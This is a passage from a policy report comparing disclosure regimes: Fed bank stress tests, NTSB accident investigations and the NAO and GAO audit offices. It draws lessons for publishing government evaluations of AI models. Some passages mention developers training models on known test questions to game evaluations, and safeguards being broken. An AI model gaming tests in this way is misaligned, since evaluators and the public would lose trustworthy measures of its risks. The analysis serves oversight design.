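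The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) acknowledged that publication departed from the usual practice of confidentiality. The Fed hoped that clearer information would reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. In the harsher of its two scenarios, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years, and their loan loss rate would be higher than in the 1930s. Nine banks had enough capital to withstand that scenario, and the other ten had to raise a total of $74.6 billion.

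Two days later, *Banks Won Concessions on Stress Tests* (Enrich, Fitzpatrick and Eckblad, 2009), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Fed had cut several of the shortfalls after two weeks of intense bargaining. At least half of the banks had objected to their preliminary results, according to the article. Some said that the Fed had underestimated their future revenue and cost-cutting, and others wanted credit for deals they had not yet completed. Officials worried that Wells Fargo, whose chairman had called the tests "asinine", might sue.

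The Fed's own report also contains a "before" figure for each bank, which is its shortfall at the end of 2008, before any allowance for later events. The two sets of figures differ, as this table shows in billions of dollars:

| Bank | Earlier figure in the Journal | Fed's figure before adjustment | Final shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | about 35 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Bank of America | more than 50 | 46.5 | 33.9 |
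| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| SunTrust | not given | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| PNC | none | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| GMAC | not given | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| All ten with a shortfall | not given | 185.0 | 74.6 |

For Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, the Fed published both the earlier figures, which match the Journal's, and the lower final ones, so it did not hide these reductions. It attributed them to asset sales, exchanges of securities and profits in the first quarter of 2009.

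Citigroup accounts for most of the overall reduction. On 27 February, well before the preliminary results, it announced an offer to exchange $58.1 billion of preferred stock for common stock, the kind of capital the banks were short of. Subtracting that from $92.6 billion leaves $34.5 billion, which may be the source of the Journal's figure of about $35 billion. Citigroup's executives then persuaded the Fed to count the benefit of other pending deals. Counting them was reasonable if they were almost certain to go through, but they had not yet brought in any capital.

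Bank of America's reduction is harder to trace. If the Journal's source was right that the first estimate was above $50 billion, the earliest figure in the Fed's report was already at least $3.5 billion lower. A spokesman for the bank said "It wasn't lobbying" and attributed the change to first-quarter results and mistakes in the regulators' analysis.

### Errors or concessions

Fed officials gave much the same explanation to the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had set up to monitor the bank rescue. They said some press reports had used preliminary figures from before the adjustments, and suggested that commentators had therefore mistaken the delay in publication for a negotiation. The panel also reported that some banks had sent more detailed information to correct errors and double-counting.

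Some of this is easy to believe, since SunTrust reportedly found mathematical mistakes in the Fed's work. Some changes went against the banks. The day before publication, PNC's executives thought they needed no new capital, then learned they were $600 million short. GMAC's shortfall rose by almost $5 billion after adjustment.

An examiner can check an arithmetic mistake or a signed contract of sale, so changing a figure for either reason is a correction. A bank's forecast that it will earn more and spend less is much harder to check, so lowering a shortfall because of one looks more like softening. The Fed accepted some of the banks' arguments and rejected others, but did not list them in its report. It also combined the effects of all the later events into one figure for each bank, so the panel could not tell whether looser accounting rules had reduced the shortfalls. The panel calculated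 that they could have done so by up to about $5.6 billion.

The panel could not settle the question. It had asked the Treasury for documents on 30 March and the Fed on 11 May, but received the first of them only on 5 and 8 June, just before its report came out on 9 June. It could not tell how far the figures given to the banks in April differed from those the public saw in May. Congress's audit office, the GAO, later obtained the initial results, the adjustments and the Fed's reasons for them. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) concluded that the process had mostly succeeded in promoting transparency, and its summary of findings contains no accusation that the Fed made improper concessions. This is fairly reassuring, but GAO's report came 16 months after the results.

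The Fed's choice of capital measure may have mattered more than the bargaining. It used "tier 1 common capital", although many experts had expected a better-known measure that includes unrealised losses. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets calculated that the other measure would have added more than $68 billion to the total shortfall, almost doubling it. The Fed's choice was defensible because common equity absorbs a bank's losses first. An AI evaluator makes similar choices, such as how many attempts to allow a model, and a developer that can influence them beforehand has less need to argue about the report.

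Bank of America also issued a public statement on the day of the results, saying that the regulators had underestimated its income and, in many cases, overestimated its loan losses. Investors could therefore read the government's figure and the bank's objection together.

### From choice to duty

The Fed's next round came in 2011, when it began a yearly review of banks' capital plans, which set out the dividends banks want to pay. Publication was at the Fed's discretion, and it released a description of the first review but withheld individual banks' results, including whose plans it had rejected. Some banks later announced their own rejections. The Fed published individual results again in 2012, and the first tests under Dodd-Frank followed in March 2013.

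The Fed published stress test results in 2009, withheld them in 2011 and published them in 2012, all before it had completed a test under the Act. The law is therefore only part of the reason for the Fed's openness, but since 2013 publication has no longer depended on the preferences of the Fed's leaders.

In February 2026 the Fed decided to freeze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027 while it revised its models, so that year's test results would not change how much capital any bank had to hold. An agency with no duty to publish might have been tempted to withhold them. The Fed released the results in June anyway, and the biggest banks passed, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*.

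### Corrections after publication

Banks can still win changes, but some now come after the first figure is public. In 2024 the test implied a stress capital buffer of 6.4% for Goldman Sachs. Its chief executive complained publicly, and the bank asked the Fed to reconsider. Zawya's *US Fed sets large bank capital levels after stress tests* reports that the Fed lowered the buffer to 6.2% after receiving more information, partly because of how it had treated certain past expenses unlikely to recur. Outsiders who doubt that decision can see both figures and the reason for the change.

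The Fed also makes mistakes. In September 2020 it admitted using the wrong loss rates for certain investments, which had inflated the projected losses of five banks. *Fix to Fed stress test snafu lowers two banks' capital charges* reported that the Fed then reduced the capital requirements of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. In 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) added a dated note to its report explaining that Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon had submitted incorrect data, and marked the column of figures it had revised.

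An AI evaluator could easily publish a similar note. If a developer shows after publication that a test script was faulty, the evaluator can correct the score, explain why and leave the old score visible. Correcting errors before release is still better for the developer, because an incorrect finding can do damage in a day. But private corrections leave outsiders with the same problem the Congressional Oversight Panel had in 2009.

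### What investors learn from the results

Early studies of bank share prices reached mixed conclusions about whether investors learned anything from the published stress test results. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, thought this was partly because the usual method averages the price movements of all the tested banks. If good news raises one bank's shares by 3% and bad news lowers another's by 3%, the average is zero and investors appear to have learned nothing.

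To solve this, they averaged the size of the movements and ignored their direction. They first estimated how much a bank's shares would have moved with the wider market and subtracted that from the actual movement. They then added up the remainder over three days around each announcement, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. They did this for nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Fed disclosed stress test information, and compared the tested banks with other large banks that the Fed had not tested.

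Around most of the nine dates, the tested banks' shares moved significantly more than usual. Trading volume was also more than 1% higher than expected on a typical date. The price of insurance against a bank's default moved by more than 4% relative to an index, although this was statistically significant only in 2009. Reactions were stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt. Shares in untested banks moved too, especially those that usually rose and fell with the tested banks' shares. Investors therefore seem to have learned something about the whole industry.

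These results suggest that the disclosures contained new information, though perhaps not much in calm years. Two authors worked at the New York Fed, part of the system that runs the tests, but anyone with share prices can use their method. The authors acknowledge that most of the nine dates fell in a fairly easy period for banks, when few failed.

Investors seem to learn more from the size of a bank's capital shortfall than from whether it has one. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino studied the 2009 test and found that investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares did worse at banks with larger gaps than expected. Investors would have learned little from a report that gave only a pass or a fail. The same may be true of AI models. Most specialists could guess that a new model's safeguards can be broken, but they would learn more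 from how many hours it took to break them.

### How disclosure could do harm

Economists have also argued that publishing test results can harm the financial system. Flannery and colleagues set out to check several such concerns, including Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra's 2014 suggestion that official results might drive out private research. An analyst has less reason to spend months studying a bank if the government is about to publish its own assessment. If analysts stop doing this research, investors depend on one official model, and its mistakes go unnoticed.

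Disclosure may also discourage banks from sharing risks. Banks lend to one another partly as insurance, because none knows which will be short of money next month. Once a test has identified the weak banks, the strong ones may refuse to lend to them, and that insurance would be lost. Banks might also choose their business to suit the test, lending more where the Fed predicts low losses even if the loans are not especially sound or useful.

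Flannery and colleagues found little sign of any of this. More analysts followed the tested banks after disclosure began, and their forecasts became no less accurate. The banks did not significantly change their mix of loans or reduce lending and borrowing among themselves. But the study distinguished only broad categories of loan, so it would have missed a bank that moved from safer to riskier borrowers within a category. It also could not show what would happen if the Fed published bad results in a panic. When the Fed published the 2009 results, the Treasury had promised capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately, which made bad news much safer to publish. Only GMAC eventually needed public money to fill its capital shortfall.

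### The dispute over secret models

For years the law has required the Fed to publish stress test results, but banks did not know exactly how it calculated them. The Fed's models estimate each bank's losses in a given scenario, which helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Banks thought it unfair to be bound by a calculation they could not check, and the 2020 error supported their objection. Two professors who reviewed the 2009 test for the Congressional Oversight Panel also complained that outsiders could not replicate the Fed's approach, though they thought it reasonable and conservative.

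Critics of disclosure answer that a bank can game a test if it knows how the test works. Suppose the Fed's model puts recession losses on a certain kind of loan at 2%, when the true figure is 6%. While the model is secret, the bank has no particular reason to make more of these loans. Once the model is public, the bank can make many more of them and still pass comfortably, even as it becomes more fragile. If every bank does this, they will all be exposed to the same mistake. Supporters of disclosure can reply that an outside expert who reads the model may spot the error and tell the Fed. Much depends on whether the Fed corrects such errors faster than banks exploit them, and there is no experience yet to judge by.

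In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the tests, and the same month groups representing the banks sued it in a federal court in Ohio. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* explains their claim that the tests' secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment*, filed the next year, asked the court to decide the case without a trial and to rule by 31 October 2025.

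The Fed published its proposals on 24 October, a week before that date. It proposed to disclose the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and to invite public comment on the scenarios every year and on any important model change before using it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The board approved the proposals six to one, with Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, voting against.

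The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counts only five responses. Several trade associations mention in a letter that they had sent one (SIFMA, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) described the final scenarios as "substantially similar" to the draft. Banks have lawyers and economists to answer such consultations, and most other people do not, so a comment process open to everyone may still give the industry most of the influence.

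The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will seek public comment on scenarios and important model changes, and will average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, adds that averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only results from models on which the public has commented. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much affecting their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the greater loss, which should make the test a little harder to game.

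Barr warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the tests and, in turn, the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, thought the tests were increasingly hollow and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements, and instead use them flexibly to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. These arguments are about whether the method should be secret, and neither side's case depends on hiding the results.

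### What AI testing could borrow

The form of the duty is the most useful part to copy. A statute could require the US centre to publish a summary for each model it tests, and a rule could set the contents and the deadline. The statute itself should require the summary to name the model and give the main scores. Otherwise an agency could describe its testing in general terms and leave out the individual results, as the Fed did in 2011.

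The deadline would need some adjustment for AI models. A fixed date of 30 June works for banks because they are all tested on the same schedule. Developers release models throughout the year, so publication would have to be due within weeks of the end of the test or the model's release, whichever was later.

It would be risky for an AI evaluator to copy the Fed's new openness about methods in full. A bank that knows the scenario can change its loans and investments, but this takes time and shows in its accounts. A developer can train a model on known test questions much more quickly. The evaluator could publish the types of task, the scoring rules and the number of attempts, but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. It could also let an outside auditor check the questions.

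The largest difference is that the Fed can compel banks to supply data. In 2009 the 19 banks had several thousand people preparing information for the test, even at banks whose executives were furious about it. A bank cannot respond to a bad result by refusing next year's test. The US centre and UK AISI depend on developers' goodwill, so they might lose access if they had a duty to publish. The European Commission is closer to the Fed's position, since it can fine a developer that refuses access. Amending the EU's AI Act to require publication of a summary would therefore carry less risk than imposing the same duty on the US centre or UK AISI.

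Even the Fed relies heavily on the companies it tests. In 2009 it estimated losses on the mortgages that each bank reported, without checking whether the bank held them. In 2023 two banks submitted false data, apparently by mistake, and the errors reached the published report. An AI evaluator that runs the model itself can at least see what the model does, but it must still trust the developer's word that customers will get the same version.

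## Accident reports of the US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says Congress charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It also has a statutory duty to publish. Its investigators rely on engineers from companies they may later blame, as AI evaluators rely on developers. The Board establishes what happened and recommends changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft or order a manufacturer to change a design, so its influence depends largely on what it publishes.

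The Board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it independent as of April 1975. The department also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and whose mistakes can contribute to a crash. The US centre has a similar conflict of interest, because it belongs to a department that promotes American industry.

### A duty to report on each investigation

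Section 1131 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Board to report on the facts and circumstances of "each accident investigated by it" and to put the report on its website free of charge. The Board cannot withhold a report to avoid embarrassing a manufacturer or a government official.

The Board's duty to report applies only to accidents it investigates. It must investigate every civil aircraft accident but can choose which highway crashes to examine. A similar law covering "each model tested" would let an AI evaluator avoid an awkward report by not testing the model. Congress has partly dealt with this problem for the Board in another section of the U.S. Code, which makes it list each year the accidents it was required to investigate but did not, and explain why.

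Unlike the Federal Reserve, the Board has no fixed date for publication. Since 2024, if a report is not finished within two years of the accident, the Board must give the reasons to one committee in each house of Congress and then report its progress every 90 days. This suits investigations of unpredictable length, because the Board can take the time it needs but cannot quietly drop a report. A law on AI evaluations could use the same method with a limit of a few weeks, since two years would be far too long.

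The Board also keeps a public docket for each investigation, which contains much of the evidence behind the report. An outside engineer can use it to check whether the evidence supports the report's conclusion. The 2024 law gave the Board two years to put all its dockets online, however old. Until it finishes, the Board must tell Congress each year how many dockets it could not post and why, according to CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, which reproduces the provision.

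### Confidential evidence

A manufacturer's drawings and test data often contain trade secrets. Section 1114 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the Board disclose them to the public "to protect health and safety". The Board must first notify the company and let it comment, in writing or in a closed session, unless the delay would endanger people. The Board then decides whether to disclose. In 2024 Congress extended the section to other confidential business information, which protected more of companies' material and also defined how the Board could release it.

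When the Board discloses such information, it must do so in a way designed to preserve confidentiality. This is an odd condition for a public release, and presumably means that the Board should reveal no more than safety requires. The Board must also keep secret any information that a company volunteers outside an accident investigation, if it finds that disclosure would discourage companies from volunteering more. An AI evaluator that depends on voluntary access is closer to this second situation, so a law that copied section 1114 in full might protect the developer more than the public.

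The Board may not release cockpit recordings, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. It does so at the public hearing or, if there is none, when it places most of the other factual reports in the docket. The Board therefore chooses the extracts, whereas OpenAI limited what METR could quote about the Hugging Face hack.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. Under section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a Board report in a civil action for damages. Without this rule, one sentence about poor training could be worth millions of dollars to a plaintiff, and the company's lawyers would have good reason to fight over it. The Board interprets the rule as covering its own conclusions, but accepts that courts may admit its investigators' factual reports. The rule probably reduces the pressure companies put on the Board over wording but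 doesn't remove it, since a report still affects a company's reputation and plaintiffs' lawyers can learn from it where to look. A similar rule for AI evaluations would weaken a developer's argument for controlling the text. It would also disadvantage people harmed by a model, who would have to prove in court what the government had already found.

### Keeping other officials out

The Secretary of Transportation and other federal agencies may take part in an investigation, but section 1131 bars them from the decision on probable cause, the Board's formal conclusion about why the accident happened. The Board can ask the Secretary to gather the facts of an accident, but only if nobody has alleged that the government was at fault. If the Attorney General concludes that an accident may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead, though the Board may continue its own work.

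Under Section 1113 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Board must send its budget requests, testimony and comments on legislation to Congress at the same time as to the President, and no other agency may insist on reviewing them first. If the White House cut the Board's budget after an unwelcome report, Congress would know how much the Board had asked for. The head of the Board can also tell a committee about a problem without clearing the testimony with the administration. No such law protects the US centre.

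The law on open meetings makes late changes to a report harder to hide. A majority of members may discuss business in private only if they take no vote, and only with the Board's general counsel and a member from each political party represented on the Board present. Section 1111 of the U.S. Code then requires the Board to publish a list of attendees and a summary of the discussion. For an active investigation, it does so on the day it adopts the report. These rules do not cover earlier drafting by staff, so they would not reveal a finding that an investigator left out of the first version.

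### The party system

The company that built an aircraft knows it best, so the Board invites manufacturers, airlines, unions and others with technical knowledge to become "parties" to an investigation. The parties supply experts who help examine wreckage, recover data and reconstruct events. The FAA also takes part.

The parties' role is limited to the facts. The NTSB (2024) told Boeing in a letter that "no outside entities participate in our analysis", and only the Board may determine the cause or issue recommendations. A party can submit its own proposed findings and probable cause in writing, which the Board normally puts in the public docket. A manufacturer that thinks the pilots were mainly to blame can make its case in full, and readers can see which arguments the Board rejected.

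Public submissions are a good alternative to private negotiation over a draft. If OpenAI had answered METR's draft on the Hugging Face hack with a public submission, outsiders could have judged its objections. A developer would still need a private way to point out passages that contained secrets or a working method of attack.

In return for access, each party signs an agreement not to release information from the investigation without the Board's approval, and a Board regulation, 49 CFR 831.13, imposes the same ban. The ban covers off-the-record conversations with journalists. Until the Board adopts its final report, only its own staff may speak publicly about the investigation, and they may give only facts they have verified, so the company cannot publish a more flattering account first.

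### The sanction of Boeing in June 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight over Portland, Oregon. Boeing signed the Board's party agreement two days later. In March the Board reminded the company in writing of its duty to protect investigative information.

On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, a senior vice president at Boeing, briefed journalists on quality improvements in the company's factories. Lund disclosed unpublished information about the door plug and speculated about the cause. The Board asked for details, and Boeing supplied a transcript. Some of what Lund had said was inaccurate or new to the Board's investigators. A week earlier Boeing's chief engineer, Howard McKenzie, had said that an incident on a Southwest Airlines flight had "nothing to do with design or manufacturing", although the Board was still investigating it and had not ruled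 out either.

The Board considered removing Boeing from the door plug investigation but chose a lesser penalty. It announced the decision on 27 June in NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the Board was producing. The Board would subpoena the company to appear at an August hearing but, unlike the other parties, Boeing could not question anyone there. The Board also informed the Justice Department, which was already investigating whether Boeing had complied with an earlier settlement over two fatal crashes. Boeing said it deeply regretted some of its comments, which it had intended as an acceptance of responsibility, according to Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information on 737 Max Door Plug*.

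Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) called such sanctions rare. They worked as a threat because Boeing had more to lose than the Board. A party to an investigation learns early what went wrong with its product and can start to fix it. Boeing lost part of that advantage, while the Board could still subpoena its records and witnesses. By contrast, if the US centre excluded a developer for breaking a similar rule, the centre would probably lose access to the model it was testing.

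The silence rule also hurts companies that the press has wrongly blamed, because they must wait for the Board to correct the record, possibly for more than a year. In this case the Board adopted its report in June 2025, over 17 months after the accident. It blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing.

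A rule this broad would be impractical for AI, since developers have to describe a new model when they release it. A narrower rule could forbid developers from characterising the government's results before the evaluator publishes them. It would need a short time limit, because otherwise a minister who delayed the report would also silence the developer.

### RAND's criticism

The strongest criticism of the party system came from a study that the Board had commissioned. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), the research institute RAND pointed out that the companies best placed to help an investigation are often the ones that victims' families will sue. These companies have a reason to steer investigators away from evidence that would be expensive in court. RAND thought this danger was greatest in complex accidents, where the Board's staff might lack the expertise to notice. It wanted the Board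 to rely less on the parties by also using experts from universities and government laboratories who had no stake in the outcome, but it did not propose abolishing the system.

The Board has kept the party system. In the letter to Boeing, it made its usual arguments that decades of experience had shown the system to be the most effective way to investigate major accidents, and that parties help find facts but do not analyse them.

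That defence answers only part of RAND's argument, because analysis depends on which facts the investigators have. A company engineer who never mentions a relevant test can influence the conclusion without reading the draft. The Boeing case is a mild example, since journalists at the June briefing heard things that the Board's investigators had not been told, though this does not prove that Boeing withheld them deliberately.

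The Board has some protection against bias from the parties to an investigation. An airline, a pilots' union and an engine maker may all be parties to the same one, and each has a reason to expose facts that shift blame to another. AI evaluations usually lack this check because the developer is the only company involved. RAND's remedy of using independent experts is therefore even more relevant to AI, although many of the experts who understand the newest models have worked for the companies that make them, or hope to.

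### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The Board sometimes disagrees with another government. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia led the investigation because the accident happened there. The Board represented the United States, where Boeing had designed and built the aircraft. Boeing and others gave the Board technical advice.

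Under international rules, the country leading an investigation sends its draft report to the other participating countries. If it does not accept their comments, they can ask it to attach the comments to the final report. The Board agreed with Ethiopia that the aircraft's flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false data from a sensor, but thought the draft paid too little attention to the crew's response. It sent comments, found the revised draft inadequate and sent longer comments.

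Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022 without the longer comments and linked only to an earlier version of them. The Board put the current version on its own website within days. In January 2023 it published further comments disputing Ethiopia's explanation for the false data. Ethiopia had blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production, while the Board thought an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor.

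American law allowed the Board to respond quickly. Section 1114 generally forbids it to release records of its part in a foreign investigation until the other country issues its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. The two years ended in March 2021, after which Ethiopia could no longer stop the Board from publishing its comments.

The Board was not neutral. Its comments placed more weight on the pilots and less on a manufacturing fault, which suited an American manufacturer that had advised its team. Publication helps even readers who suspect bias, because they can compare the two explanations with the evidence. If a compromise had been negotiated instead, readers might never have known that the governments disagreed about the sensor.

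UK AISI and the US centre have issued joint reports. An agreement between them could include a similar right, allowing each to publish its own view after a fixed period if they disagreed about how dangerous a model was. The agreement would have to bind both governments, because otherwise the White House could order the American side not to publish.

### Accidents and pre-deployment tests

By the time the Board starts work, the accident is usually public knowledge, so relatives, journalists and members of Congress will notice if no report appears. A pre-deployment evaluation may be unknown to anyone but the evaluator and the developer, in which case nobody else would notice a missing report. An AI law modelled on section 1131 would therefore also need to require the evaluator to announce each test no later than the model's release.

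The Board can also decide what to reveal more easily than an evaluator of AI models can. A report on a loose door plug gives little help to anyone who wants to cause another accident, but a report on a model that can break into company networks may describe an ability that criminals could use that day. The Board's approach would suit investigations of AI incidents better than evaluations of models. After the Hugging Face hack, for instance, a public body with the Board's powers could have set the scope of the inquiry itself.

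The Board's investigative powers matter as much as its duty to publish. Under section 1113 it can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and if a company refuses, it can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The court may punish continued refusal as contempt. A manufacturer that expects a bad report therefore cannot prevent the investigation by withdrawing its cooperation, as an AI developer can in Britain or the United States.

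### Removing the Board's members

The President appoints the Board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may come from one party. By statute, the President may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". For decades this protection supported the others, because a member could approve a report that embarrassed the administration without risking dismissal.

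In May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the Board's vice chairman, and Brown sued. AIN's *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed Without Explanation* (2026) reported that a second member, Todd Inman, was dismissed in March 2026 while that lawsuit was continuing. The White House later cited reports that Inman had drunk on the job and harassed staff, and Inman denied the allegations, according to Funk's *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct* (2026). Inman had been the lead member at the scene of the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people. Fortune (2026) noted that dismissals from independent agencies were very rare before 2025. There is no public evidence that either removal was meant to change an accident report.

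The Supreme Court then removed much of the legal basis for such protection. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the President, who must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the commission's members from dismissal at will. The dissenting justices objected that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

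On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The officials who publish the bank stress tests therefore keep that protection, but a new AI agency could hardly claim a comparable history.

The Court did not rule on the Safety Board. It declined to define executive power fully, but said an agency exercises it when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". The Board could argue that finding facts and making recommendations is not an exercise of executive power, but it also enforces subpoenas against companies and hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. By early November 2026, a judge had upheld Brown's removal and rejected a claim of racial discrimination (Moore, 2026, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial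 Discrimination Claim*).

Other courts are still working out how far the ruling goes. The Supreme Court declined to hear a case about the National Labor Relations Board, leaving a dismissed member's removal in place (Law360, *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*). In mid-November, an appeals court considered removals from two obscure boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

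The Board still has a duty to publish after these rulings. Even a new member appointed to please the President must obey section 1131, and the Board must still explain late reports to Congress. But a member who can lose the job at any time has less reason to resist a request to soften a conclusion, and the statute does not prescribe the wording.

Congress can still use procedural rules to protect an agency. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for decisions, or setting a voting threshold high enough to require support from the minority party. The Safety Board already needs three members present to act. But under that rule, a president who removed three members without replacing them would leave the Board unable to adopt any report.

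*Slaughter* also makes it hard to give an AI evaluator both enforcement powers and leaders who are protected from dismissal. An agency that could force developers to hand over models, and fine those that refused, would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the President could dismiss its leaders at will. A body that only tested models and published results would have a better argument for protecting its leaders, but Brown's defeat suggests that even this argument might fail, and developers could refuse to let the body test their models.

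## Audit offices that report to a legislature, and an inspector who reports to a minister

After *Slaughter*, an American body that publishes unwelcome findings may be safer outside the executive branch. National auditors already report to legislatures, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) to Congress and the UK National Audit Office (NAO) to Parliament. Both examine how the government spends money, and would be of little use if the President or a minister could stop their reports. Britain's immigration inspector also examines a government department, but that department decides when to release the inspector's reports, and in February 2024 it was holding 15 of them.

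### The National Audit Office

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office (NAO), can examine whether a public body has used its resources economically, efficiently and effectively. Section 8 of the National Audit Act 1983 gives the auditor general a right to see any of the body's documents reasonably required for the examination, and to demand explanations from whoever holds them. The auditor general may not question the merits of the body's policy objectives, so a report could criticise a department for overpaying for an aircraft carrier but could not criticise the policy of having one.

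Under section 9, the auditor general "may report" the results to the House of Commons, which is a power to publish but not a duty. This power is still much more secure than UK AISI's freedom to publish, because ministers cannot order the auditor general not to use it. Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the auditor general is an officer of the Commons, not a servant of the Crown, and has "complete discretion" over what to examine and how. The Committee of Public Accounts, a group of MPs that questions officials about the NAO's findings, can propose subjects, which the auditor general must consider but need not adopt.

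The Prime Minister can appoint an auditor general only with a vote of the Commons and the agreement of the committee's chair, who is traditionally an opposition MP. The auditor general serves one non-renewable ten-year term, so has no reason to please ministers in the hope of reappointment. Removal requires a request from both Houses of Parliament. For two years after leaving office, a former auditor general may not work for the Crown or any body the auditor general audits. A similar rule for AI evaluators could cover jobs with developers.

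The 2011 Act also makes it harder to put financial pressure on the NAO. A commission of MPs reviews its budget and puts it to the Commons, and the Treasury can only advise. If the NAO or its staff become liable for a breach of duty during an audit, public funds cover the cost. Fear of a lawsuit led Betty Dong's team to withdraw their thyroid paper, and a similar indemnity would remove much of that fear for an AI evaluator.

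The same Act requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to produce the official forecasts for the economy and public finances at least twice a year. The office must publish its reports, lay them before Parliament and send the Treasury a copy. The clause on publication is only a few lines long, and Parliament could write a similar one for UK AISI.

### The Government Accountability Office

GAO can take an agency to court for withholding records. Under Section 716 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, GAO's head, the Comptroller General, sends the agency a written request. The agency has 20 days to answer. If it still refuses, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the President and Congress, among others, and sue after another 20 days. The Comptroller General cannot sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence. The President or the White House budget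 director can block a lawsuit over some other records by certifying that disclosure would substantially harm the government's operations.

GAO can choose its own subjects, but it must evaluate a government programme if either house of Congress orders it to or a committee responsible for that programme asks. A committee could ask GAO to examine the US centre without a new law. GAO could demand the centre's access agreements and unpublished evaluations, then report how many findings the centre had withheld and at whose request. It would have to keep the records as confidential as the centre does, so the public might not see the findings themselves. The section of law that requires this confidentiality does not authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress. GAO would find it harder to examine the classified tests set up by the June 2026 executive order if the President designated them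 as foreign intelligence.

Such an audit would come too late to affect the release of a particular model. GAO also could not use the audit to gain access to a developer's systems, because it can subpoena a company's records only if a law or agreement already gives it access to them.

An AI evaluator modelled on GAO could probably test models and publish the results, but not fine a developer for refusing to take part. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give an officer under its control the power to carry out the laws. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, is under Congress's control because only Congress can start the removal process, according to Justia's summary of the case.

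### The dispute over GAO's next head

The President nominates the Comptroller General and the Senate confirms the choice. According to the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties must first recommend at least three people. The Comptroller General serves a single term of 15 years and cannot be dismissed by the President. Congress can remove the Comptroller General by impeachment, or by joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty.

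The last Comptroller General, Gene Dodaro, finished a full term in December 2025, and an acting head has run GAO since. On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to head GAO (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). GAO had repeatedly found that the administration was illegally withholding money Congress had approved. The budget office's director, Russ Vought, called GAO "hyper partisan", and the administration argued that an office of the legislature had no authority over the executive branch.

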